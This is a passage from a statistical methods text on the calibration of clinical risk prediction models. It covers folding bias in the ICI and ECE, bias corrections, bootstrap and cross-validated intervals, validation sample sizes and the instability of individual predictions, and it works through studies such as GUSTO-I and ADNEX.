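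Real populations are unlikely to be as irregular as the second one above. If similar people have similar risks, an analyst can learn about one person's risk from others like them, and a large audit that finds nothing counts in the model's favour. But with many predictors, estimates of true risk improve slowly as the sample grows. If the analyst assumes only that risk changes gradually with each of ten continuous predictors, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/12), where n is the number of people in the sample, according to a standard result that Barber cites. Halving the error therefore takes about 4,000 times as many people.

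## Bias and uncertainty from a finite validation sample

Every measure of calibration is estimated from a limited number of people, so chance affects it. Chance can move the calibration intercept and slope in either direction, but it mostly raises the ICI, E50, E90 and ECE because these measures ignore the sign of each deviation. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a positive ICI in any real sample, and in a small sample the ICI can be large enough to make the model look poorly calibrated.

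### Why the ICI of a perfect model is not zero

At a predicted risk p, let e = g(p) − p be the height of the true calibration curve above the diagonal, which is negative if the curve is below the diagonal. Let ê be the estimate of e from a validation sample. With a good smoother, ê varies between samples but is right on average. The ICI, however, averages |ê|. If e is zero, one study may put the curve 3 percentage points above the diagonal and another 3 points below it. The two estimates average zero, but their absolute values average 3 points. Sadatsafavi and colleagues call this folding bias, because taking the absolute value folds the negative half of the distribution onto the positive half.

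The size of the bias depends on e and on the standard error σ, which is the standard deviation of ê across repeated studies. If ê has a normal distribution, the average of |ê| is the mean of a "folded normal" distribution:

μ(e, σ) = σ√(2/π) · exp(−e²/(2σ²)) + e · [2Φ(e/σ) − 1]

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When e is zero, the formula reduces to σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ, which is the noise floor. A standard error of 0.03 therefore gives an average distance of 0.024 even if the model is exactly right. For the same standard error, in percentage points:

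| True distance from the diagonal | Average estimated distance | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 0.1 |

The average estimated distance is almost the same for a model that is 1 point off as for a perfect one. When the true distance is 6 points, the estimated difference hardly ever has the wrong sign, so taking its absolute value adds almost no bias.

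The noise floor of the ICI is the average of 0.8σ over the people in the sample. Standard errors shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the floor takes about four times as many people. The smoother can also add bias. If it flattens real bends in the curve, it lowers the ICI and hides part of the folding bias.

### Plug-in and inversion corrections

Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose two kinds of correction, both of which need only the estimated curve and its standard error at each person's predicted risk. The plug-in method treats the observed distance as if it were the true one, calculates how much folding would inflate it, and subtracts that amount:

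corrected distance = |ê| − [μ(ê, σ̂) − |ê|]

The inversion method looks for the true distance that would produce the observed one on average. It solves μ(x, σ̂) = |ê| for x. If the observed distance is below the noise floor, no true distance fits, and the method returns zero. With a standard error of 3 percentage points, the corrections are:

| Observed distance | Plug-in | Inversion |
|---|---|---|
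| 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Each method has a local and a global version. Local plug-in replaces negative values with zero before averaging over people, whereas global plug-in lets them offset positive ones and only prevents the final ICI from being negative. Local inversion solves the equation separately for each person. Global inversion shrinks the whole curve towards the diagonal by a single factor k between 0 and 1, chosen so that

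Σ μ(k·|êᵢ|, σ̂ᵢ) = Σ |êᵢ|

The corrected ICI is then k times the raw one. In an example with 248 people, the raw ICI was 0.055 and the noise floor was 0.043. Solving the equation gave k = 0.68 and a corrected ICI of 0.038.

The plug-in method removes too little bias when the model is well calibrated. Folding bias is largest at a true distance of zero, but the observed distance is almost never zero, so the method evaluates the bias formula at a point where the bias is smaller. For a perfectly calibrated model, the estimated bias averages only √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the real bias, because adding a second layer of noise to the first multiplies the typical deviation by √2.

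### How well the corrections work

To test the methods, Sadatsafavi and colleagues used their simulations with an omitted squared term or interaction, and added scenarios in which the prediction model was exactly the formula that generated the outcomes. The validation samples had between 250 and 4,000 people, with 1,000 repetitions per scenario. With loess curves, the averages over all scenarios were:

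| | Raw ICI | Local plug-in | Global plug-in | Local inversion | Global inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect models: average estimate | 0.0245 | 0.0180 | 0.0139 | 0.0149 | 0.0083 |
| Imperfect models: average size of bias | 0.0087 | 0.0044 | 0.0026 | 0.0030 | 0.0024 |
| Imperfect models: average absolute error | 0.0127 | 0.0112 | 0.0112 | 0.0110 | 0.0124 |

For perfect models, global plug-in removed 43% of the bias, close to the theoretical 41%, and global inversion removed 66%. The remaining bias of 0.0083 is hard to avoid because a corrected ICI can't be negative. Samples in which chance makes the curve look too good therefore can't offset those in which it looks too bad.

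For imperfect models, global inversion reduced the bias by 72% but the average error by only 2%, because the corrected values varied more from sample to sample. Global inversion also overcorrected in some scenarios, such as the one with a squared term and an average true ICI of 0.040. With generalized additive models instead of loess, its average error was 10% larger than that of the raw ICI.

The corrected distances also give corrected values of E50 and E90. Only global inversion changed E90 much. In perfect models it reduced the average E90 from 0.046 to 0.015, while local plug-in reduced it only to 0.043. E90 depends on the points where the observed curve is furthest from the diagonal. The local methods count most of the distance at those points as real error, but global inversion also uses the rest of the curve.

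Real data can show the bias too, if a fixed model has a lower ICI whenever the validation sample is larger. Sadatsafavi and colleagues split the 40,830 patients of the GUSTO-I heart attack trial into 8,830 for development and 32,000 for validation. They fitted one model of death within 30 days to all 8,830 development patients and another to 500 of them, and validated both on random samples of different sizes. The averages over 100 repetitions were:

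| Validation patients | Model from 8,830 patients: raw ICI | Corrected | Model from 500 patients: raw ICI | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0130 | 0.0067 | 0.0194 | 0.0144 |
| 2,000 | 0.0071 | 0.0041 | 0.0170 | 0.0155 |
| 8,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0033 | 0.0164 | 0.0160 |
| 32,000 | 0.0044 | 0.0039 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 |

The corrected values come from global inversion. With 500 validation patients, the better model's raw ICI of 0.0130 was barely above the noise floor of 0.0120, so nearly all of the apparent miscalibration was due to chance. For the model developed from 500 patients, global inversion corrected too much in the smallest validation samples, giving 0.0144 compared with about 0.0158 in the largest. Local inversion gave 0.0158 in both.

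Sadatsafavi and colleagues recommend global inversion as the default. The results support this for models that may be well calibrated, where the raw ICI is most misleading. For a model whose ICI is several times its noise floor, the choice of method matters little and the raw value is adequate. Since the better method depends on the unknown true ICI, it seems sensible to report the noise floor beside the raw and corrected values.

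### Earlier corrections for squared and binned errors

The bias is easier to remove from squared distances, because the average of ê² is exactly e² + σ², so one can subtract an estimate of σ². Weather forecasters worked on this problem before medical statisticians did. They split the Brier score into parts, including the calibration loss, usually by grouping similar forecasts. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, showed that the usual split overestimates how much recalibration could improve the score. An unbiased split is impossible, so Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, proposed one with smaller biases.

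Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, studied the same correction for machine-learning models. For bins with nₖ people, event rate ȳₖ and average prediction p̄ₖ, the corrected squared error is

Σₖ (nₖ/n) · [(ȳₖ − p̄ₖ)² − ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/(nₖ − 1)]

Without the subtraction, every bin adds about ȳₖ(1 − ȳₖ)/n to the total, so the bias grows in proportion to the number of bins. If 1,000 people all have a correct predicted risk of about 20% and the analyst uses 15 bins, the bias is 15 × 0.16/1,000 = 0.0024, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 5 percentage points between predicted and observed risk. Kumar and colleagues proved that the number of people needed to estimate the squared error to within half its value grows roughly with the number of bins for the uncorrected estimate, but only with its square root for the corrected one. With 100 bins, the uncorrected estimate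 therefore needs about ten times as many people.

They found no such formula for the ordinary ECE, which uses absolute errors, so they simulate new event rates around the observed ones, measure how much the ECE rises, and subtract the rise. This is also a plug-in correction, so it too should remove too little when the model is good. In their experiments on image classifiers, the corrected ECE was still much closer to the value from the full dataset than the uncorrected ECE was.

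Binning also biases the estimate downward, because errors of opposite sign cancel within a bin. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the net effect in simulations based on ten real image classifiers, where they could calculate the true calibration error. The ECE could be too high or too low, depending on the sample size and the number of bins, and its upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less bias than bins of equal width.

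Roelofs and colleagues' own method increases the number of equal-sized bins as long as the event rate rises from each bin to the next, and keeps the last number that meets this condition. It assumes that the true calibration curve never falls, which is plausible for most models but wrong for some, such as a logistic regression that omits a strong U-shaped effect. To test whether a better estimate leads to better choices, they also used the estimates to choose among three recalibration methods for each of the ten classifiers. The choice based on their measure matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error in seven cases, and the choice based on the standard ECE did so in three. For perfectly calibrated models, however, the method that subtracts the bias was more accurate than theirs.

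### A cross-validated estimate

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid folding by using different people to find the direction of an error and to measure its size. They divide the validation sample into five parts. For each part, they fit a recalibration model to the other four and use it only to decide whether the held-out predictions are too low or too high. Let sᵢ be +1 if the recalibration model puts the event rate above person i's predicted risk, and −1 if it puts it below. The estimate of the ICI is

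(1/n) · Σ sᵢ(yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)

A term averages |e|, the true distance, where the direction is right and −|e| where it is wrong. The estimate therefore can't exceed the true ICI on average, and a wrong direction lowers it only slightly where the curve is close to the diagonal. For a perfectly calibrated model, there is no correct direction, but the terms average zero whichever direction the recalibration model predicts.

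The four-group model, which predicts 15% for A and B and 70% for C and D, shows how an error in the direction of miscalibration can lower the estimated ICI. The event rates at these predictions are 20% and 60%. If the recalibration model correctly estimates a rate above 15% for the first prediction and below 70% for the second, the estimated ICI averages 0.025 + 0.050 = 0.075, the true value. If it wrongly estimates a rate below 15% for the first, the estimated ICI averages −0.025 + 0.050 = 0.025.

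Berta and colleagues tested their method on 176 binary classifiers. They kept the real predictions but drew new outcomes from a known calibration curve that another model had learned from the real data. Most estimators that use the same people for fitting and measuring overestimated the absolute error in 69% to 98% of the simulated datasets. Variants of the new method did so in 13% to 34%. The new method's typical estimate was 84% of the true value for the absolute error but only 37% for the squared error. Estimating the squared error requires the recalibration model to get the size of each error right as well as its direction.

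A lower bound on average is useful for showing that a model is miscalibrated, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. In the same experiments, the ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins did about as well on the absolute error. Estimators without cross-validation were also better at ranking competing models by absolute error, probably because the bias is similar for all models on the same data and cancels when they are compared. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting. Sadatsafavi and colleagues add that the cross-validated method doesn't provide E50 or E90, or handle patients who leave a study early. They also note that it may be more robust to a smoother's bias because it uses only the direction of the estimated miscalibration.

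### Small groups look worse calibrated

The bias cancels when two models are compared on the same validation sample, but not when one model is compared across two groups of very different size. Suppose the true calibration curve is 1 percentage point from the diagonal everywhere, both in a group of 5,000 people and in a group of 500. If the standard error of the estimated curve is 1 point in the large group, it is about 3.2 points in the small one. The average estimated ICI is then 0.012 in the large group and 0.026 in the small one. An auditor comparing these values would conclude that the model is more than twice as miscalibrated in the small group, although its true miscalibration is the same in both.

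Such differences in group size are common. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite a comparison in which the largest racial or ethnic group was more than ten times the size of the smallest. Auditors who report only the group with the worst calibration make the problem worse, because the highest miscalibration estimate often comes from the group with the noisiest estimate.

Poor results in small groups may be real, because a group with few people in the validation sample usually had few in the development sample too, and the model may really be worse for them. A raw ICI mixes this real error with the effect of sample size, so a developer can dismiss a real problem as noise, and an auditor can mistake noise for a problem.

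Correction reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The better heart attack model had an average raw ICI of 0.0130 with 500 validation patients and 0.0048 with 8,000, a difference of 0.0082. Global inversion reduced this difference to 0.0034. An auditor can also draw random samples from the larger group that match the size of the smaller one, then compare ICIs. The noise is then similar in both groups if their predicted risks have similar distributions.

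### Intervals for the intercept, slope and curve

If a study were repeated many times, its 95% confidence intervals would include the true value 95% of the time. The logistic regression that estimates the calibration intercept and slope also provides their standard errors, and each interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. An example with 500 people in the CalibrationCurves documentation has a slope of 0.82, with an interval from 0.67 to 0.98. This suggests overfitting, but it could be severe or negligible.

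A small validation sample gives an imprecise estimate of the calibration slope. In their 2016 simulations, Van Calster and colleagues developed a model on 10,000 patients. Its slope was 0.75 (standard error 0.27) when they validated it on 100 new patients and 1.00 (standard error 0.03) when they validated it on 10,000. With 100 patients, the 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 1.28, so the apparent overfitting could easily be due to chance.

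The intercept is easier to interpret after converting it to a risk. ADNEX's intercept is 0.81, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.01. If the slope is 1, women with a predicted risk of 10% have an actual risk between 17% and 23%. The uncertainty is considerable, but every value in this range is far above 10%.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend plotting the calibration curve with pointwise 95% limits, which give a separate interval for each predicted risk and are widest where few people have similar predicted risks. In the CalibrationCurves example, the lowest predicted risk is 0.6%. The curve is at 5% there, with limits of 0% and 18%, so the plot can't show whether the model underestimates such low risks.

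Pointwise limits are too narrow for judging the curve as a whole. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value, so the chance that at least one misses is higher. For the logistic calibration curve, which has only an intercept and a slope, the chance that the band formed by these intervals contains the whole true curve can be as low as 85%. To raise it to 95%, the band must extend 2.45 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96, and more flexible curves require still wider bands.

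The GiViTI calibration belt, named after the Italian intensive care research group that developed it, is a confidence band for the whole calibration curve. The method models the log odds of the event as a polynomial in logit(p̂), adding higher powers only if a statistical test supports them. The belt is the area covered by all the versions of this curve that a test doesn't reject at the chosen level. If the belt lies entirely above the diagonal between predicted risks of 20% and 40%, the analyst can conclude that the model underestimates risk in that range, with no further correction for having looked at the whole plot. The belt depends on the fitted polynomial, which can smooth over a narrow bend in the curve.

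The Brownian-motion test for running totals also covers the whole range of predicted risk at once, and it needs no smoother.

### Why the usual interval for the ICI excludes zero

The ICI has no simple standard error, so analysts usually use the bootstrap. For the ADNEX data, Van Calster and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples of 894 women from the original 894, with replacement, so that some women appeared several times and others not at all. They calculated every measure in each sample and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the limits of the interval. The results before and after recalibration were:

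| Measure | Before: estimate | Interval | After: estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.934 | 0.833 to 1.051 | 1.000 | 0.892 to 1.126 |
| ICI | 0.094 | 0.074 to 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.009 to 0.038 |
| ECE | 0.091 | 0.072 to 0.117 | 0.017 | 0.019 to 0.050 |

After recalibration, the bootstrap interval for the ECE doesn't contain the estimate, because resampling adds noise to data that are already noisy. The original calibration curve deviates from the diagonal partly by chance, and each bootstrap curve deviates by chance from the original curve. For a perfectly calibrated model, these two sources of noise make the average bootstrap ICI about √2 times the expected ICI of a single sample. The effect is small for the original ADNEX model because its real miscalibration is much larger than the noise.

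A 95% percentile bootstrap interval for the ICI never contains zero. The ICI is an average of absolute values, so it is positive in every bootstrap sample, and the interval's lower limit, the 2.5th percentile, is positive too. A reader who checks whether the interval contains the ideal value, as they would for the calibration slope, will therefore reject every model, including a perfectly calibrated one.

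Sadatsafavi and colleagues suggest applying global inversion or global plug-in within each bootstrap sample. Either method can return an estimate of exactly zero. If it does so in at least 2.5% of the samples, the 95% interval starts at zero, and the data are compatible with moderate calibration. Nobody has yet studied how often these intervals contain the true ICI. The intervals may still be somewhat too high, because each bootstrap sample contains two layers of noise and the standard errors computed from it reflect only one. A formal test of moderate calibration is better understood for the narrower question of whether the data are compatible with perfect calibration.

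### How many people a validation needs

In 2016, Van Calster and colleagues recommended using at least 100 people with the event and 100 without to estimate the calibration intercept and slope, and at least 200 of each for a flexible calibration curve. They based this on earlier studies and their own simulations, in which they validated a correct model on samples of 100 to 1,000 people with an event rate of 50%. The flexible curves varied more from sample to sample than the slope did, so they need more data.

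The rule is easy to apply, but it ignores the model and the precision validators need. In the heart attack trial, 7% of patients died, so 200 events require about 2,900 patients. With 2,000 patients, the better model's average raw ICI was still 60% higher than with 32,000. Roelofs and colleagues found that detecting a typical error of 2 percentage points took more than 10,000 cases, and that with fewer than 500, only errors above 10 points could be detected reliably.

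Palazón-Bru and colleagues also objected to using a single sample size requirement for all models. In their simulations of an intensive care score, the number of deaths needed ranged from 42 for the loosest limit on the ECI to 430 for the strictest. Simulation can adapt the sample size to the model, but researchers still have to decide how much error is acceptable.

Riley, Debray and colleagues made that decision explicit in a 2021 paper on the minimum sample size for external validation. The validators choose how narrow the confidence intervals should be for the ratio of observed to expected events, the calibration slope, the AUROC and net benefit. They calculate the sample size for each and use the largest. For the ratio of observed to expected events, a well-calibrated model and an event rate r give

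n = (1 − r) / (r · SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the ratio's logarithm. An interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 requires an SE of 0.051. With an event rate of 40%, this takes about 580 people. With an event rate of 5%, it takes about 7,300, of whom 365 have the event, so the rule of 200 events would fall well short.

The slope also depends on how widely the predicted risks vary. Let L = logit(p̂) and w = p̂(1 − p̂). For a well-calibrated model,

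n = 1 / (SE² · J), where J = mean(wL²) − [mean(wL)]² / mean(w)

Suppose a model gives the four equal groups their true risks of 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. The averages are mean(w) = 0.19, mean(wL) = −0.049 and mean(wL²) = 0.184, so J is 0.171. Estimating the slope to within ±0.2 with 95% confidence requires a standard error of 0.2/1.96 = 0.102, and therefore about 560 people, including 225 with the event. The rule of 200 events gives nearly the same answer here.

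A sample with 200 events estimates the calibration slope much less precisely if the population contains only groups B and C, with risks of 30% and 50%. The event rate is still 40%, but J falls to 0.041 and the required sample rises to about 2,340 people. With 200 events, or 500 people, the margin of error for the slope is ±0.43. Halving the width of the interval in either population requires four times as many people. Reliable results for separate groups, such as men and women, require a large enough sample from each group.

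These formulas require the event rate and the distribution of predicted risks, which validators may not know before the study. A Bayesian calculation replaces a single guess with a range of possible values and their probabilities. Suppose event rates of 5% and 10% are equally likely, and the target is again an interval from about 0.9 to 1.1 for the ratio of observed to expected events. Planning for the average rate of 7.5% gives about 4,700 people, which is too few if the rate is 5%. Validators who want a 90% chance of reaching the target therefore need about 7,300 people.

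Narrower confidence intervals are not always worth the extra data they require. Van Calster and colleagues note in their guidance on predictive AI that confidence intervals for clinical utility conflict with the principles of decision analysis. A doctor has to choose a treatment now, and should choose the option with the highest expected benefit even if its advantage is uncertain. More data are valuable only if they might change that choice. In 2023, Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues applied this reasoning to validation studies with value-of-information analysis, which calculates how much net benefit decision-makers can expect to lose by choosing on current evidence rather than with full knowledge.

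In the ADNEX data, the model's net benefit at a threshold of 10% was 0.0144 higher than that of advanced surgery for everyone. With a standard error of 0.0054 and no other evidence, the chance that surgery for everyone is better is about 0.4%. Averaging the possible losses from a wrong choice over a normal distribution gives an expected loss of less than one true positive per 100,000 women. If the same results had come from 100 women, the standard error would have been 0.016, the chance of a wrong choice 19%, and the expected loss about 1.7 true positives per 1,000 women. A larger study could then have been worthwhile. The actual sample of 894 women was enough for this choice at this threshold, although the calibration slope could still be anywhere between 0.83 and 1.05.

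## Uncertainty from the development data, the modelling choices and the population

Confidence intervals from a validation study treat the model as fixed. But its developers fitted it to one sample, and another sample of the same size would have given different coefficients and therefore different predicted risks for the same patients. Suppose a development sample contains 50 people from group B of the four-group example, whose true risk is 30%, and the model estimates a separate risk for each group. In 95% of such samples, the predicted risk for group B would be between about 17% and 43%.

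### How far one patient's risk can move

Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, simulated this variation in a population with known true risks. Half of the people had the event, one predictor determined the risk, and ten others were noise. The researchers drew 1,000 development samples of each size, fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to each sample, and applied all the models to the same 100,000 people.

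The stability of a model can be assessed at four levels: the average predicted risk, the distribution of predicted risks, the predictions for subgroups, and the predictions for individuals. When models were developed from samples of 100 patients, 95% of them had an average predicted risk between 42% and 58%. For one person with a true risk of about 50%, the predictions ranged from 14% to 85%.

The calibration curves became stable at smaller sample sizes than the individual predictions did. With 385 patients, the minimum that published sample-size criteria require in this setting, most curves were fairly close to the diagonal, but individual predictions still varied widely. Even with 5,000 patients, someone with a true risk of 50% could get a prediction about 10 percentage points too high or too low.

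A rough calculation for ordinary logistic regression, without the lasso, shows how a model can have a good calibration curve but unstable predictions. With 385 patients, each noise variable gets a coefficient that typically differs from zero by about 0.13. Together with the error in the intercept, these errors shift a typical patient's log odds by about 0.4, upwards for some patients and downwards for others with the same true risk. A patient with a true risk of 50% therefore gets a prediction between about 30% and 70% in 95% of samples. Most of these shifts average out on the calibration curve, where the predictions are only slightly too extreme, with a slope of about 0.94.

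### Refitting on bootstrap samples

Real developers have one sample and don't know the true risks. Riley and Collins recommend that they imitate repeated sampling with the bootstrap:

1. Use the original model to predict the risk p̂ᵢ of every person i in the development sample.
2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the development sample, with replacement.
3. Repeat the whole model-building procedure on the new sample, including any selection of predictors and tuning.
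4. Use the resulting model to predict everyone's risk in the original sample.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times.

If p̂_bi is the prediction for person i from bootstrap model b, and there are B such models, the person's mean absolute prediction error is

MAPEᵢ = (1/B) · Σ |p̂_bi − p̂ᵢ|, summed over the B models

In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) applied the method to the GUSTO-I heart attack data. They fitted a lasso model for death within 30 days, first to all the patients and then to a random sample of 500.

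| | 40,830 patients (2,851 deaths) | 500 patients (35 deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average MAPE (percentage points) | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Largest MAPE (percentage points) | 2.7 | 14 |
| Bootstrap predictions for a patient with a predicted risk of 20% | 15% to 25% | about 0% to 80% |

The AUROC did not reveal the instability in patients' predicted risks. When the researchers applied the bootstrap models from the small sample to that sample, 95% of the AUROCs were between 0.77 and 0.82. But some patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance that a refitted model would put them below a treatment threshold of 10%. Instability matters less when it doesn't affect treatment. If a patient's predictions range from 30% to 100% and the threshold is 10%, every model leads to the same decision.

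The modelling method also affects stability. In another GUSTO-I sample of 752 patients, Riley and Collins found an average MAPE of 1.9 percentage points for a lasso model and 4.7 for a random forest with default software settings. Limiting the depth of the trees reduced the forest's average MAPE to 1.9. When they held back 300 patients to recalibrate this shallower forest, its average MAPE rose to 4.5, because both development and recalibration now had too little data.

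Averaging the predictions of many bootstrap models (bagging) reduces instability, but the result is harder to interpret than a single model. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) proposes using the bootstrap to stabilise a single model instead. Developers can also plan for stability before they collect data. In slides on the Stata package pmstabilityss, Ensor contrasts the usual sample-size calculations, which target average performance, with ones that target the precision of individual risks.

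The word "error" in MAPE can mislead, because the bootstrap compares predictions with the original prediction and not with the true risk. Over repeated development samples, the squared error for a person with covariate pattern x has two parts:

E(p̂ − p\*)² = (E p̂ − p\*)² + Var(p̂)

The bootstrap measures only the variance of the predictions, so stable predictions are not evidence of strong calibration. If a score gives 20% to groups A and B and 60% to groups C and D, fitting it to a million patients makes its MAPE practically zero, but every prediction is still wrong by 10 percentage points. Unstable predictions, however, are evidence against strong calibration, because widely different predictions for one patient can't all be close to that patient's true risk.

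### Kinds of uncertainty

The development sample is only one source of uncertainty in a model's predictions. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) separates the randomness of the event itself ("aleatoric" uncertainty) from three kinds of uncertainty that come from not knowing the best possible model ("epistemic" uncertainty). These kinds relate to strong calibration in different ways.

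| Uncertainty | What could have been different | Relation to strong calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the event | Which of the patients with a given true risk have the event | Remains even if every predicted risk is right |
| Estimation | The development sample | Moves p̂ away from p\*, less so in large samples |
| Model | The type of model, its predictors, its tuning | Moves p̂ away from p\*, or changes p\* if the predictors change |
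| Applicability | How hospitals define and measure things, and which patients they treat | Changes p\* |

To compare the sizes of these effects, the researchers developed models that estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They set aside 100 real patients from Leuven for testing and generated synthetic patients for large development samples. All the models started from the same six predictors. The researchers used 33 modelling strategies, such as logistic regression, random forests and different ways of selecting predictors. They combined each strategy with six ways of defining variables and handling missing values, and with patients from each of three hospitals, in Leuven, Rome and Malmö. They fitted each of the 594 combinations to 100 random samples, which gave 59,400 models for each sample size.

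The table compares these models with 100 models that differed only in their development sample. The 95% range is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of a patient's predictions, averaged over patients. Disagreement is the average share of models that put a patient on the opposite side of the 10% surgery threshold from the majority.

| Patients per development sample | Estimation only: 95% range (points) | Disagreement | All sources: 95% range (points) | Disagreement |
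|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 22 | 6% | 46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 2% | 41 | 11% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 1% | 39 | 11% |

More data reduced estimation uncertainty to a fifth but hardly affected uncertainty from other sources. Even with 10,000 patients per sample, the predictions for one patient covered nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%.

Barreñada and colleagues stress that the models performed well on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93. But some models were poor. Even with 10,000 patients, the rescaled ECI ranged from below 0.01, which is almost perfect, to 0.55, and some models led to worse decisions than a default strategy. A validation study would have identified many of the poor models, and the predictions of the remaining models would differ less. Two-thirds of the combinations also used patients from Rome or Malmö, while all the test patients came from Leuven.

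The choice of candidate predictors is the usual source of the reference class problem, but the researchers didn't vary it, and they think they probably underestimated the full uncertainty. The 95% range depends on which 594 combinations they chose, so it isn't an interval with a 95% chance of containing a patient's true risk.

### Separating model uncertainty from validation uncertainty

Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, bring estimation uncertainty into the validation study. Let Q̂ be the estimate of a performance measure, such as the calibration slope, θ the model's coefficients and d the validation sample. If both θ and d could have been different, the law of total variance splits the variance of Q̂ into two parts:

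Var(Q̂) = Var_θ[E_d(Q̂ | θ)] + E_θ[Var_d(Q̂ | θ)] = σ²_M + σ²_V

The first part, σ²_M, is the variation between models that other development samples would have produced. The second, σ²_V, is the chance variation from a finite validation sample, which is all that an ordinary confidence interval covers. Two percentages summarise the split:

M² = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_V) and V² = σ²_V / (σ²_M + σ²_V)

Validators can estimate both without the development data if the developers have published the coefficients with their covariance matrix (their standard errors and how their errors are correlated):

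1. Draw a new set of coefficients from the normal distribution that the published estimates and covariance matrix describe.
2. Use these coefficients to predict everyone's risk in the validation sample.
3. Calculate the performance measure and its usual sampling variance.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3, for example 5,000 times. The variance of the performance values estimates σ²_M, and the average of the sampling variances estimates σ²_V.

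The sampling variance of the ICI and C\* has no simple formula, so each repetition also calculates these measures in one bootstrap sample of the validation data. The variance of the bootstrap values estimates the total variance, and the variance of the differences between the bootstrap and original values estimates σ²_V. Subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of σ²_M.

The case study uses data from two regions of the GUSTO trial. The researchers developed a penalised logistic regression with six predictors on 1,231 patients outside the United States, 99 of whom died, and validated it on 1,717 American patients, 95 of whom died.

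| Measure | Estimate | Usual 95% interval | Interval with model uncertainty | M² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Event rate minus average predicted risk | −0.017 | −0.028 to −0.007 | −0.037 to 0.002 | 73% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |
| ICI | 0.018 | 0.009 to 0.027 | 0.002 to 0.034 | 68% |
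| Net benefit above the better default, 10% threshold | 0.015 | 0.006 to 0.024 | 0.005 to 0.025 | 26% |

The development sample barely affects the Brier score, because most of it comes from the randomness of the outcomes, which is the same for every model. The calibration slope depends on the size of the coefficients, so redrawing the coefficients changes the slope substantially. For net benefit, M² was 58% at a threshold of 2% and 39% at a threshold of 5%.

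These shares also depend on the sizes of the two samples. Sadatsafavi and colleagues repeated the analysis with development and validation samples of 680 to 20,415 patients. When the two samples were the same size, each contributed about half of the uncertainty in the calibration measures. Most of the uncertainty in the Brier score, the AUROC and net benefit came from the validation sample.

In this case study, M² covers only estimation uncertainty because the researchers treated the modelling strategy as fixed in advance. In the ovarian cancer example, the modelling choices and the population mattered more than the development sample once that sample was large. A low M² therefore doesn't show that another team would have produced a similar model.

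### Judging the model or the process that made it

Whether to include model uncertainty depends on what a validation study is meant to assess. It can assess the published formula, which is fixed, or the process that produced it, which would produce a different formula if repeated. Sadatsafavi and colleagues want validators to report both.

The usual and wider intervals can lead to different conclusions. In the case study, the average predicted risk was 1.7 percentage points too high. The usual interval for this error excludes zero, but the wider one includes it. The wider interval concerns the performance of the model that the developers would have obtained from unlimited development data, so it is no reason to think that the published formula might be right on average. A hospital that installs the formula will use the published coefficients, so the usual interval is the right one for judging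 whether the model overestimates risk in a given setting.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues argue for the wider interval because adopting a model is costly to reverse. A guideline committee has to pay for software, training and changes to clinical routines. Developers often revise successful models, and if another development sample could easily have produced a much worse model, the next version may perform quite differently from the one that passed validation. Committees that need accurate risks to discuss with patients might then wait for a larger development study, while those that care only about treatment decisions at a 10% threshold could go ahead. The researchers also observe that people already distrust models from small samples, which would make little sense if only the published formula mattered.

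The size of the development sample is useful evidence about individual risks even after a successful validation in a large sample. If a model fitted to 500 patients has a calibration curve on the diagonal in 50,000 new patients, it is moderately calibrated there, however it was developed. The curve doesn't establish strong calibration, because even 50,000 patients are too few to check every covariate pattern, and imprecise coefficients cause errors that cancel among people with the same prediction.

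### How many patients a calibrated model needs

Ebrahim compared calibration tests in a simulation designed mainly to compare the calibration of a new type of neural network with that of established methods. The simulation also shows how often a development sample of a given size yields a calibrated model. Ebrahim knew every simulated patient's true risk, so the results contain none of the noise that outcomes add in a real validation study. Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the margins for calling one model better than another, in October 2026, before the main run.

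The main part has 48 scenarios. They combine development samples of 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 patients with event rates of 3%, 10% or 30% and four shapes of true risk: straight-line effects, curved effects, interactions and an asymmetric link between the predictors and the risk. Each scenario has eight predictors, one of which is pure noise. Ten further scenarios change details such as the number of noise variables, and another 1,000 designs have randomly chosen settings.

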